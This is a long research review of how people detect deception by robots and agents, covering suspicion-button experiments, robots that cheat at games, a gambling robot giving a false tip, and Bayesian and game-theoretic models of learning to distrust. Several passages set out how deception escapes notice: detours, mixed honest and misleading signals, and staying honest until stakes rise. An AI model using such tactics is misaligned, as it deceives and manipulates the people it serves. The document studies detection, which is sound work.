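A viewer who sees a robot go straight towards an MRI scanner can suspect that somebody has tampered with the robot without suspecting that the robot is trying to mislead anyone. This still counts as suspicion under Bobko and colleagues' definition, but suspecting ill intent is different from suspecting deceit, and a single button can't record which one the viewer suspects.

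The button design also makes the presses harder to interpret. Viewers had to press "Suspicious" before they could press "Stop", so even a viewer who was already certain of danger had to report suspicion first. When viewers stopped a harmless agent, they did so on average less than one step after pressing "Suspicious". They had probably already decided to stop the agent and pressed "Suspicious" only to unlock "Stop".

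The experiment also lacked an agent that takes a deceptive route to a harmless goal, so every deceptive agent was also dangerous. A robot could, for example, stop at three empty corners on its way to a charging point. If viewers flagged it more often than a robot that went straight there, the detours alone must have aroused suspicion.

Viewers who pressed "Safe" for a dangerous agent had clearly been misled, so these presses give a small hint of how often the disguise worked. Viewers did this in 11.6% of trials with deceptive agents and 6% of trials with openly dangerous ones. The difference is too small to rely on, since those percentages represent only about ten and five trials.

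All the participants were warned from the start that some agents might have bad intentions, as were the people who judged paths at checkpoints for Liu and colleagues. The button experiment therefore can't show how long people take to become suspicious without a warning. The warning could have raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

A warning doesn't always have this effect. Gay and colleagues had 32 air force officers supervise an unmanned vehicle that sometimes came under cyber-attack, with an automated system that was supposed to alert them. An attack and an alert together made the officers more suspicious, but an alert alone did not. When the alert was false, 95.3% of their responses were highly desirable. Gay argues in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* that an alert prompts operators to look for more information, and that what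 they find may then make them suspicious. Unlike viewers of the videos, who could only keep watching, the officers could investigate and find nothing wrong.

### Whether deception delayed suspicion

On average, viewers let deceptive agents take 14 more steps than openly dangerous ones before flagging them. Problems with both the averages and the length of the routes make it unclear whether the detours concealed the danger for those 14 steps.

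The averages include only trials in which viewers pressed the relevant button. For harmless agents, the average press of "Stop" came after 12.6 steps, earlier than the average press of "Suspicious" at 13.6, even though viewers had to press "Suspicious" first. This is possible because viewers stopped only about half of the harmless agents they had flagged, so the "Stop" average covers fewer trials. The average of 30.2 steps for deceptive agents also leaves out the 11.6% of trials in which viewers never pressed "Suspicious".

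Survival analysis deals with this problem. Researchers developed it to study how long patients live, and it counts a patient still alive when a study ends as having survived at least that long. A trial without a press would likewise count as "not suspicious by the end of the video". *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) used the method to study when people chose to move a trust slider while watching a robot pick up and place objects. In the button experiment, the missing trials are probably too few to change the order of the dangerous agents, since viewers flagged all four at similar rates.

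The length of the routes is the bigger problem. A shoe-tying plan is long by design, so even a viewer who flagged every agent halfway along its route would have taken more steps to flag the deceptive ones. Masters and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the steps before each press by the length of the plan, but their accounts of the outcome conflict. They write in their results that the differences between behaviours remained after scaling. In their discussion, they write that the setting mattered more than the behaviour, and give F(4, 274.7) = 7.67, p = .687 for behaviour. Those two numbers can't both be right, because an F of 7.67 would mean a p-value far below .001, and a p-value of .687 would require an F of about 0.57.

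Their other figures allow a rough check. For deceptive agents, the gap between "Suspicious" and "Stop" averaged 4.38 steps, or 10.5% of the plan, which implies a plan of about 42 steps. Repeating the calculation for the other dangerous agents gives these estimates:

| Agent | Steps before "Suspicious" | Estimated length of plan | Share of plan before "Suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous | 16.2 | 21 | 77% |
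| Loitering | 22.3 | 32 | 71% |
| Obfuscating | 23.9 | 31 | 78% |
| Deceptive | 30.2 | 42 | 72% |

By this estimate, viewers flagged every kind of dangerous agent about three-quarters of the way through its plan, and the delay for deceptive agents disappears. The estimate is imprecise because it divides one average by another and uses lengths only from trials in which viewers pressed "Stop", so small differences in the last column mean nothing. But it fits the version of the analysis in which behaviour made no difference after scaling.

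The distances seem to show that concealment helped. Viewers let deceptive and obfuscating agents come about three steps closer to a dangerous goal than other agents before flagging them, and a test that combined the two types found a clear difference (F(1, 176.4) = 14.03, p = .0002). But these figures are hard to reconcile with the step counts. An openly dangerous agent takes the shortest route, so its steps taken and steps left should add up to the length of that route. The averages add up to 31, but the estimate above gives a route of 21 steps, and in the warehouse and hospital the goals were on average only about 18 to 21 steps from the start. The longer delivery plans may explain part of the gap. The rest is unexplained, so the distances are weak evidence that the detours hid anything.

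### Other ways to follow suspicion over time

Many researchers ask people about their suspicions only afterwards. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) arranged video calls between 200 people and AI agents with synthetic faces and voices, without telling people that they would be talking to an AI. After the call, they asked people how long they had taken to realise it. 80.5% said within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. The most common clue was unnatural movement, which a person could notice that quickly. But the question itself revealed that the caller was an AI, and some people may not have wanted to admit that they had been slow to realise it.

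In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 people took phone calls from AI callers, and 82% said they had recognised an AI at once or after a few exchanges. However, they said this only after the researchers had told them the callers were AI, and people can recognise an AI without suspecting its motives.

A joystick can record suspicion as it rises and falls, unlike a button that works only once. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013), 33 students and 11 trained camera operators watched one-minute clips of real street surveillance. They pushed the joystick further forward the more suspicious the scene looked, and a computer recorded its position 100 times a second. Operators were no more suspicious than students on average, but they agreed with one another more from moment to moment.

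Howard and colleagues also tracked where viewers looked. Shortly before a group's suspicion rose, its members tended to look at the same part of the screen. Joystick movements lagged behind gaze by about 0.6 seconds for students and 2.2 seconds for operators, perhaps because operators spent longer evaluating what they saw. A button press probably also lags behind the moment a viewer first notices something odd, and a later press doesn't necessarily mean the viewer was less alert. However, the clips showed people, and there was no record of those people's real intentions, so the ratings can't be scored as hits or false alarms.

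Studies of machines more often track trust than suspicion. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026), Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in an automated satellite-surveillance system every 30 seconds while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A model that followed changes in brain activity over time matched the ratings better than one that treated each moment separately. But the system's mistakes were not attempts to deceive, and people can lose trust in a system that is often wrong without suspecting it of deception.

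*Using Noninvasive Brain Measurement to Explore the Psychological Effects of Computer Malfunctions* (Hirshfield, 2014) came closer to measuring suspicion. It used light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain while computers malfunctioned, and the changes correlated with how suspicious people said they were in surveys after each session. But a computer can malfunction without anyone deceiving the user, so the signal could also reflect frustration or extra mental effort. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) examines whether brain activity alone can distinguish people's reactions to a robot's moral violation from their reactions to its poor performance. A physiological measure would have to make this kind of distinction before it could replace the button.

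Such measures would suit studies of robots that play tricks on people. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) studied a robot that teases people while handing them something, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. It relied mainly on questionnaires and recommends adding behavioural and physiological data.

Programs can report suspicion as often as researchers like. In *WOLF* (2025), language models play Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, and rate one another's honesty after every statement. Each player's running suspicion score is 70% of the latest rating plus 30% of the previous score. If a player's score is 0.2 and the next statement gets a suspicion rating of 0.8, the score rises to 0.62. If the statement after that is rated 0.2, the score falls to 0.33. A single remark can therefore outweigh everything before it, although the paper compares the score to the way people settle into trust or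 distrust only after repeated patterns. Howard and colleagues' joystick recordings would be a better guide to how quickly people's suspicion rises and fades.

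## Games with a robot: a trick or a mistake?

A person playing a game against a robot often sees exactly what the robot did but has to decide why. If the robot claims to have won a round it lost, it may be cheating, or its camera may have misread the player's hand. Machines malfunction often enough to make a fault believable, and a player who accepts that explanation has no reason to accuse the robot of cheating.

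Dragan and colleagues, reviewing earlier games, reported that people commonly put a robot's deception down to error unless it was very obvious. This tendency could delay suspicion of deceit or prevent it altogether. The evidence supports the pattern for small or ambiguous acts, but in one game most of the players who received a single false tip accused two desk lamps of conspiring against them.

### A false result and a changed hand

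In 2010, Short, Hart and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot the size of an infant. Hart's slides for a university course, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three versions of the game, each 20 rounds long. In the fair version, the robot played without cheating. In the "verbal cheat" version, it announced in three rounds that it had won when it had lost or tied. In the "action cheat" version, it also changed its hand to the winning gesture.

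Players thought the robot was malfunctioning when it made false announcements and cheating when it changed its hand. They also engaged more with the robot that changed its hand and were more willing to see it as an agent, something that acts for its own reasons. Players who faced the fair robot were bored.

If players had judged only by how often the errors helped the robot, they should have been equally suspicious of it in both versions. Suppose Nico's camera had misread the player's hand in three random rounds. Each misreading would have had a one in three chance of turning a loss or a tie into an announced win for the robot, so all three would have helped it in only one game in 27. The odds would be the same if a fault had changed the robot's hand at random.

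They probably considered what kind of fault could cause each act. A single familiar error, such as misreading a hand or playing the wrong recording, could cause a false announcement. To change its hand and win, the robot has to register that it is not winning, work out which gesture would win, and move its fingers. It is hard to think of a malfunction that would do all three.

Changing the hand is also more open than making the false announcement. The player sees the robot do it and knows who was really winning, so the robot cheats without deceiving. The false announcement could mislead someone, but probably not a player who can see both hands. The experiment therefore shows when people think a robot broke a rule on purpose, but it didn't require players to discover that they had been misled.

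### Who gains from the cheat

Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) varied whether a robot's cheating helped the robot or the human player. According to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), the robot cheated to win, to lose, to tie a round it was losing, or to tie a round it was winning. Players were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, during the game and afterwards.

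Litoiu and colleagues took this as evidence that people have a "cheating detector", a sensitivity that evolved to protect them from exploitation. Negativity bias is another possible explanation, since people tend to look for an outside cause when something bad happens to them, and losing a round is worse than tying it. The result concerns how people regard the robot and doesn't show that they notice a selfish cheat more often than a generous one.

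Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck (2016), in *Can a Robot Bribe a Human*, studied generous cheating in more detail. They had 60 people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot for 50 cents a win. With half the players, the robot tried to switch to a losing gesture in five rounds, telling them either "Enjoy the extra money" or "I need your help later". After the game, it asked everyone to help with the tedious task of describing a pile of pictures.

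Only three of the 30 bribed players mentioned the robot's behaviour to the experimenter, and all three called it a malfunction. Eleven mentioned it in a written questionnaire, of whom five were confused, two thought the robot was being kind, two were disappointed, and two felt they owed the robot something. One wrote, "I don't understand why the robot cheats to let me win". Nobody, including the players who noticed the cheating, connected the free wins with the later request for help.

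These players had a good reason to report a malfunction, or to report nothing, because they were keeping the money. Sandoval and colleagues raise this possibility. The bribed players also described about half as many pictures as the others (5.5 against 10.1 on average), so more than three of them may have felt something was wrong.

Players therefore saw a changed hand as cheating when it helped the robot, and as a fault or simply puzzling when it helped them. The comparison is loose because Short's and Sandoval's teams used different robots, and only Sandoval's players are known to have had money at stake. But Litoiu and colleagues found a similar difference within a single experiment.

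### The reaction to the first cheat

Yasuda and colleagues came closest to recording players' reactions as they happened. They had 80 people play 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. The robot did something unusual the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. In one group, it changed its hand and said "Yes, I win!" In the others, it swore, insulted the player, or paused to stretch its hand.

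Two researchers then classified the players' expressions from video. Swearing and insults tended to amuse people, while cheating more often made them angry, surprised or confused. People also talked more when the robot cheated, speaking 35% of all their words during the game in the two rounds when it did so. For the group whose robot stretched its hand, the figure was 6.5%, about what you would expect if they had talked equally in every round.

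People therefore reacted strongly in the round when the robot first cheated. That is evidence against a long delay before they suspected it, but the reactions are ambiguous. An angry player has probably decided that the robot cheated, whereas a confused one may still be wondering whether it is broken. Yasuda and colleagues counted anger, surprise and confusion together when they compared cheating with swearing and insults, so that comparison doesn't show how many players had decided that the robot cheated.

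After the game, players in the cheating group were more likely than those in the hand-stretching group to write about the robot's beliefs, intentions or desires. One player felt it "was being tricky". The difference between cheating and the other two offences was not significant, so rudeness may also have made the robot seem slightly more purposeful.

### The same move by a person and by a robot

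If people excuse machines because machines break down, they should be quicker to see intent when a person does the same thing. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* with videos of Battleship, a game in which players hide ships on a grid and try to hit each other's ships by calling out squares. About half of the 179 viewers watched a man called Kevin, and the rest watched a robot with the same name. Everyone saw one video in which Kevin played honestly and one in which he moved a ship to avoid a hit and called the shot a miss. They then rated Kevin on seven-point scales.

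| Player | Intentionality when honest | Intentionality when cheating | Trustworthiness when honest | Trustworthiness when cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.02 | 5.81 | 5.38 | 1.88 |
| Robot | 4.91 | 5.29 | 5.63 | 2.36 |

Cheating raised the intentionality rating by 0.79 points for the human but only 0.38 for the robot. This would fit with some viewers making excuses for the robot, but the difference between the increases could easily be due to chance (p = .09). The question also asked about Kevin's "intentionality" in general rather than whether Kevin had moved the ship on purpose, and the researchers suspect the question confused people.

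Trustworthiness ratings, which combine ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, fell almost as much for the robot (3.3 points) as for the human (3.5 points). Viewers who thought the robot had malfunctioned would have had less reason to call it dishonest. But moving a ship to safety and then announcing a miss is blatant cheating, so the result may not apply to acts that could pass for an accident.

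### Excuses for a robot arm

The robot's behavior was more ambiguous in Dragan and colleagues' bottle game. Each of the 12 players had two practice rounds, in which the robot arm reached straight for one bottle and then straight for the other. In the next round the arm feinted, and the game had no rule against feinting.

Afterwards, the researchers asked players whether the arm had at first seemed to be going for the other bottle. Those who said yes then had to say whether they thought this was intentional. Seven thought it was. Of the other five, two put the movement down to a programmer and three gave a mechanical reason, for example that "it had to stretch its arm out".

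The two players who pointed to a programmer thought a person had designed the feint, not that the robot had worked it out for itself, so they had not really mistaken it for an accident. On this reading, nine of the 12 players thought the robot or its programmer intended the feint, and only three accepted an innocent explanation. With so few players, the true share who would accept one could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

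The practice rounds may have made excuses harder to believe, because the arm had just shown that it could reach both bottles directly. To leave some doubt, the researchers moved the bottles slightly before the last round, so a player could still think the new position required a different movement.

After the feint, players trusted the robot less (t(11) = −3.42, p < .01) and rated it higher as an opponent (t(11) = 4.60, p < .001). The changes looked larger among players who thought the move was intentional, which would make sense if people learn little about a robot's character from an accident. But with groups of only seven and five players, the study is too small to establish that difference.

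Players who thought the robot had tricked them on purpose did not always blame it. One thought the robot had feinted deliberately but trusted it as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had kept to the rules but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

### One false tip after nine good ones

A gambling game produced far more accusations. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. Two robots that looked like desk lamps took part without speaking. The "Dealer" shuffled the cards and played against the person, and the "Advisor" pressed a button to recommend a card.

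For half of the players, the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right nine times and then wrong in the last round, a double-or-nothing bet, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and bobbed up and down in celebration.

Players who followed the last tip had believed something false and acted on it, unlike people who watch a robot change its hand. The researchers avoided asking whether the robots had cheated, so that players would be free to call the tip a mistake. In open interviews, 18 of the 24 players who had received the false tip brought up the robots' intentions, while nobody in the other group did. Sixteen said the robots had worked together to deceive them (one complained, "It was their plan all along"), and two called the tip a mistake.

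At least two-thirds of the misled players therefore took a single wrong answer from a machine with no face or voice as deliberate deceit. This is the strongest evidence that people don't automatically give a machine the benefit of the doubt. However, the robots also celebrated when the false tip ruined the player. A faulty adviser would have no reason to do that, and one player mentioned that the robots "were celebrating together". A third group given the same false tip without the celebration would have shown how much difference the celebration made.

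The players' ratings are less clear than their interviews. In one task, players arranged circles on a screen to show how close they felt the robots were to each other and to the player. Players who had received the false tip put the robots closer together, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of .05 suggests, because t(46) = 1.9 corresponds to about .06 on the usual two-sided test.

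These players also rated the Advisor as less competent, which would make sense if they thought it had made an error. But viewers in Ullman and colleagues' study rated the robot slightly more intelligent when it cheated than when it played fairly. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest their players were too upset to credit the Advisor with any ability. The players may also have been rating the advice itself, which was wrong whether the Advisor was deceiving them or had made an error.

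Of the 24 players whose Advisor (a desk lamp) was always right, three felt that it was against them, even though it had only helped them win. One found it "a little condescending". None of them accused it of deceit.

### When the robot keeps the score

Players can judge a changed hand for themselves, but a referee may have information they lack. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) used a robot to declare the winner of each round. They programmed it to secretly even out the wins, hoping that people would play longer and with more interest. The trick relied on players believing that the robot could perceive the game better than they could.

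Beliefs about a robot's camera can keep people from suspecting deception. Someone who thinks the camera is unreliable will blame it for a wrong result, while someone who thinks it is better than the human eye may not realise that the result is wrong. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) cites the referee experiment for the finding that players may be unable to tell honesty from deception early in a game but grow more suspicious of the robot.

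When Vazquez and colleagues explained the trick afterwards, some players approved of it and others lost interest, mainly because they thought it unfair. Players also accepted lying by this robot more readily than lying by robots in general. By then they knew the robot had deceived them on purpose, so these opinions don't show what they had worked out for themselves.

People sometimes take a robot's false statement as a lie rather than a malfunction, even when they can check it. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes a scavenger hunt in which a humanoid robot called Robovie gave 40 students a false count of the items they had found, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% held it at least somewhat morally accountable.

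Nico's false announcements were also only words, but Robovie's cost the students money. The students could also dispute the count. Arguing gives a robot the chance to correct an honest mistake, and if it doesn't, the error starts to look less like an accident. But most students argued and only some made accusations, so many may have thought that Robovie just couldn't count.

### Robots that show signs of lying

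Esposito and colleagues propose making a robot's lies easier to recognise by having it imitate the involuntary signs of nervousness that people associate with lying, which psychologists call leakage. In their plan, a robot with an animated face gives students feedback while they play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and sometimes praises them when they have played badly. In one version, it gives this false praise calmly. In another, it widens its eyes, blinks 50% more often, raises its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on certain words, stumbles over words, and pauses for up to half a second.

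They predict that students will see the nervous liar as more human and more intentional than the calm one, and will trust it more. The paper is a proposal with no results. Its review of research on people also gives reason for caution, because most signs of lying are unreliable. Two of the more reliable signs are a higher voice and wider pupils, but few robots can widen their pupils.

Another problem with the plan is that a robot that repeats words, pauses and changes pitch may look broken instead of guilty. The proposed comparison group receives honest feedback from a calm robot, so the experiment wouldn't test whether students also distrust a nervous robot that is telling the truth. Adding a group with an honest but nervous robot would show whether signs of nervousness help people recognise lies or merely make them wary.

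Playful tricks should cause less confusion. The teasing handovers in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* work only if the customer realises they are a joke. People who know the ice cream sellers' routine have no reason to suspect a fault, though someone who has never seen it might at first wonder whether the arm was out of control.

### How malfunction could delay an accusation

A fault can delay suspicion only if it is a convincing explanation at first and becomes less convincing later. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that any odd behaviour is cheating and a 95% chance that it is a random fault. As calculated earlier, a random fault would favour the robot about a third of the time, whereas selfish cheating always would. Each odd event that favours the robot therefore roughly triples the odds that the robot is cheating.

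The result depends heavily on what the player expects and what kind of fault they have in mind:

| What the player believes at the start | Chance of cheating after one odd event | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of cheating; faults are random | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| 33% chance of cheating; faults are random | 60% | 82% | 93% |
| 5% chance of cheating; the fault always makes the robot announce a win | 5% | 5% | 5% |

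A player who starts out trusting the robot needs three odd events before cheating becomes the better explanation, while one who half expects a trick needs only one. In the last row, the player has thought of a fault that would produce the same announcements as cheating, so hearing more of them doesn't make cheating any more likely. This could be why people still blamed a malfunction after Nico falsely announced three wins.

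In the gambling game, a false tip hurts the player whether it is a mistake or a trick, so its timing is better evidence of which it was. A faulty adviser that makes one random error in ten rounds has a one in ten chance of making it in the double-or-nothing round. If a dishonest adviser always saves its false tip for that round, a player who gets a false tip then should raise their estimate that the adviser is dishonest from, say, 5% to about 34%. If the robot also celebrates, and dishonest robots are five times as likely as faulty ones to do so, the estimate rises to 72%. A single false tip can therefore be enough to justify suspicion if the circumstances are suspicious.

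People don't do these sums in their heads, but the example suggests two testable predictions. Players should accuse the robot later when they can think of a fault that would favour it, and sooner when they expect tricks. None of these games tested either prediction properly, because most researchers asked players for an explanation only after the game. A player who accused the robot then may have been sure from the first odd event or may have changed their mind a minute before. Players' growing suspicion of the referee is consistent with a delay, but they may have doubted their own eyesight before they doubted the robot.

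The games also can't show how well people distinguish tricks from real faults, because researchers had arranged every odd act. In the experiments by Short's, Yasuda's and Heimann Saadon's teams, a hidden person operated the robot. "Malfunction" was always the wrong answer, so a player who accused every odd robot of cheating would have looked perceptive. If the robot sometimes really misread a hand, researchers could measure how often players mistake a fault for cheating.

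The 498 people surveyed about stories of deceptive robots never had to decide whether a robot's behaviour was a trick or a fault, so their answers can't show how long people take to recognise a deception. According to AIhub, a website that covers AI research, the survey's researchers want experiments that come closer to real-life reactions.

Researchers could directly test whether a belief in malfunction delays accusations by slightly changing Nico's game. They would tell half the players beforehand that the robot's camera sometimes misreads hands, then ask all players after every round to choose between "fair", "faulty" and "cheating". If the belief delays accusations, the players who were told about the camera should take more rounds to choose "cheating", and the delay should be longer when Nico makes false announcements than when it changes its hand.

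## Repeated encounters: how people learn that a robot misleads them

Someone who watches the same robot several times, and sees where it ends up each time, can learn its habits and use them to interpret its current path. If a robot with two possible goals always bends its path towards the decoy, a viewer who has noticed this can predict its destination as easily as an honest robot's, because the real goal is always the other one.

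Many experiments on deceptive robots give people no chance to notice the deception. Participants in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, for example, experienced only one teasing handover, so the study can't show whether repeated teasing would become boring or damage trust more.

### Six rounds with the same disc

Dragan and colleagues tested repeated deception in their last experiment. They recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 51 who passed a control question. Each person watched videos of a disc moving through six layouts with two goals. Each video stopped halfway along the path so the viewer could guess the goal and rate their confidence, then continued to the end and revealed the answer.

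One group always saw an exaggerated path and another always saw an ambiguous one. For the third group, the disc exaggerated its path towards the decoy in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, and towards its real goal in rounds 3 and 5, to make that goal as obvious as possible.

| Strategy | Round one | Round six | All six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated every time | Misled everyone | Had lost most of its effect | Misled people less than half the time |
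| Ambiguous every time | Misled about 40% | Misled more people than the exaggerated path | Misled people about half the time |
| Mixed | Misled everyone | Viewers still tended to believe the path | Misled people most often |

The first-round results matched the researchers' earlier comparison of exaggerated and ambiguous paths, but by round six the order had reversed (F(1, 39) = 7.74, p < .01).

Over all six rounds, however, the exaggerated and ambiguous paths did not differ significantly. Dragan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people and rounds, and note that the exaggerated path's success was falling. They may be right, but an average over six rounds is also a poor test of learning, because a path that misleads everyone at first and hardly anyone later can have the same average as one that misleads half the viewers throughout.

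The mixed strategy produced significantly more wrong answers than the exaggerated path (p < .0001) and the ambiguous one (p < .001). These p-values are probably too small, because the overall test's 295 degrees of freedom (F(2, 295) = 11.92) suggest the analysis treated about 300 answers as if nearly all came from different people.

The error rate can fall because viewers stop believing the path and start guessing, which leaves them wrong half the time. It can also fall because they work out that the path always points the wrong way, and then they are hardly ever wrong. Viewers could do either without thinking that anyone meant to deceive them, and the researchers didn't ask whether they thought so.

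Group averages also hide differences between people. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* avoided this by fitting a separate learning curve to each player in a game with a human adviser. One player, whose adviser consistently misled them, came to rely almost entirely on other evidence. Another adjusted when a helpful adviser began to mislead them halfway through. A robot study, *Could social robots facilitate children with autism spectrum disorders in learning distrust* (2019), compared 20 autistic children aged five to eight with 20 other children of similar age and IQ. The autistic children were slower and less likely to learn to distrust the robot.

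### Why the mixed strategy kept people trusting

Dragan and colleagues derived the mixed strategy from a simple game. In each round, the robot signals either its real goal or the decoy. The viewer either trusts the signal and names that goal, or distrusts it and names the other. The winner gains one point and the loser loses one.

| | Robot signals its real goal | Robot signals the decoy |
|---|---|---|
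| Viewer trusts the signal | Viewer +1, robot −1 | Viewer −1, robot +1 |
| Viewer distrusts the signal | Viewer −1, robot +1 | Viewer +1, robot −1 |

Suppose the robot signals the decoy with probability p. A viewer who trusts it can expect:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If a robot misleads with probability p, a viewer can expect a payoff of 1 − 2p from trusting it and 2p − 1 from distrusting it. The viewer comes out ahead by trusting the robot when p is below one half and distrusting it when p is above one half. Both choices give zero only when p is exactly one half, so an even mix of honest and misleading behavior is the only strategy a perfectly informed viewer can't exploit.

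In round one, the robot in the experiment departed from the even mix and misled viewers on purpose, because they didn't yet expect a trick. It misled them three times in the remaining five rounds.

If honest and misleading rounds were evenly mixed, any viewer would be wrong half the time on average, no worse than with the ambiguous path. But in this experiment, a viewer who believed every signal would have been wrong in four rounds out of six. The mixed strategy therefore won because people kept trusting it while misleading rounds outnumbered honest ones. Dragan and colleagues expect the two strategies to become indistinguishable over many rounds.

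They attribute the continued trust to the honest rounds, which gave people a reason to keep believing the path. In this order, an honest round also came just before the misleading ones in rounds 4 and 6. Research on basketball suggests this may matter. In *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*, Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues (2024) showed 34 students pictures of three players who looked one way and sometimes passed the other. The players faked 20%, 50% and 80% of their passes, and the students knew these rates in advance.

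Over 360 passes, the students adapted to each player. With the player who seldom faked, they took 349 milliseconds to respond to a fake and 332 to a genuine pass. Averaged over all three players, they took equally long to respond to both. Frequent faking had made genuine passes harder to recognize, since with at least one of the players who faked more often, the students must have responded more slowly to genuine passes than to fakes.

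Much of the adaptation seemed to come from memory of the last similar pass. Güldenpenning and colleagues conclude that a player should cause opponents the most trouble by repeating a head movement while changing the direction of the pass. The disc did something similar whenever it followed an honest signal with a misleading one. But memory of the last round can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed strategy also worked in round two, after everyone had just seen the first trick.

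### How quickly an observer should learn

How much a viewer should conclude from one misleading round depends on how often they think an honest robot would look misleading by accident. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.1 to "this robot always misleads" and 0.9 to "this robot is honest, with a 5% chance of looking misleading in any round". After one misleading round, the probability that it always misleads is:

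(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.1 / 0.145 = 0.69

A second misleading round multiplies the 0.9 by 0.05 again, which gives 0.1 / 0.10225, or 0.98. An observer who expects more accidents needs more rounds to reach the same conclusion:

| Chance that an honest robot looks misleading | After one misleading round | After two | After three | Rounds needed to pass 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.98 | more than 0.99 | 2 |
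| 20% | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 6 |

With the 5% allowance, the observer should start naming the opposite goal in round two. With a 20% allowance, the path is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong in round two, so the observer should switch in round three. People who readily blame a malfunction behave like observers with a large allowance.

Researchers' instructions can influence how much allowance people make for honest mistakes. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, participants were told that an adviser might give bad advice by mistake, because the adviser didn't know everything, or because the adviser had a reason to mislead them. Giving only half the participants the first explanation would show whether it slows their learning.

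At the other extreme, an observer who rules out accidents can identify a deceiver from a single lie. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, came close to this case with a game in which a sender reported whether a hidden number was 0 or 1. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1, earned more the closer it was to the hidden number, and saw the hidden number after every round. Receivers knew that one sender in five was a machine that never lied and that the rest were people who lied about half the time.

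A single lie proved to receivers that the sender wasn't the machine. After seeing one, they moved their answer an average of 0.475 away from what the sender reported, where 0.5 means ignoring the report. Their distrust hardly changed in later rounds.

The same reasoning left receivers open to another trick. Round five was worth five times as much as any other round, and 28% of the human senders told the truth in the first four rounds and then lied in the fifth. About 22 of every 100 games had such a sender and 20 had the truthful machine, so after four true reports the chance of a lie in round five was about one half. Receivers acted as if it were about 29%. Senders who used the trick earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. Of the receivers who saw four true reports, only 24% trusted the sender more and more over those rounds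 and then became more cautious in round five.

A robot could build up trust in the same way. It only has to be honest when little is at stake.

The first calculation also shows why a mixed strategy is confusing. A single honest round disproves "always misleads", whatever came before, so the observer needs a third possibility, that the robot misleads half the time. Suppose the observer starts with probabilities of 0.1 for this possibility, 0.1 for "always misleads", and 0.8 for "honest with 5% accidents". After the first five rounds that the mixed group saw, the third possibility has a probability of 0.97, and the chance that round six will mislead is 0.49. The observer should then treat the robot's path as about as likely to mislead as not, but Dragan and colleagues' viewers still tended to believe it.

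### Twenty rounds with a robot that varies its tricks

Six fixed paths are a limited test because anyone seeing them a second time would know the answers. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021) therefore had a program choose the tricks as it went along. Sixty students each watched a simulated robot for 20 rounds and moved a slider towards the target they expected.

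The program had four kinds of path: exaggerated, switching, ambiguous and direct. The first three were deceptive, and each had a second version in which the robot finished the usual path and then turned back to the other target at the last moment.

For half the students, the program chose among the four kinds of path at random. For the other half, it used an adaptive rule that made a kind less likely after each use and favored the less-used kinds. The rule is a compromise between random choice, which can produce the same trick several times in a row, and strict rotation, which avoids such repeats but has an order people could learn. In simulations of 20 rounds, the adaptive rule's choices had an entropy of 1.98, compared with 1.79 for random choice and a maximum of 2.

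The error score again runs from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong). With the adaptive rule, the average score was 0.57 in the first round and 0.54 in the second, then stayed between 0.47 and 0.53 until the end. Only the first-round score differed significantly from 0.5. The random group's errors were similar for the first four rounds and significantly lower in every round after that.

So people learned something about the robot when it chose at random, and the adaptive rule prevented this learning. But a student would score 0.5 by leaving the slider in the middle. After the first round, the adaptive robot kept people uncertain on average and didn't push them towards the wrong target. Keeping people uncertain is also the most an even mix can achieve in the two-goal game.

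Students in the adaptive group may have learned even though their average stayed steady, because they could have got better at recognising feints and worse at believing direct paths. Ayub and colleagues predicted the second effect, reasoning that someone who has seen many exaggerated paths will take a direct one for another trick. They write that their results confirm it, but they don't report errors separately for the direct path, which would have shown how much learning to expect deception makes people distrust an honest robot.

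After the last round, the adaptive group rated how the robot had come across on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 6.81 |
| Entertainment | 6.08 |
| Deception | 4.81 |
| Trust | 2.25 |

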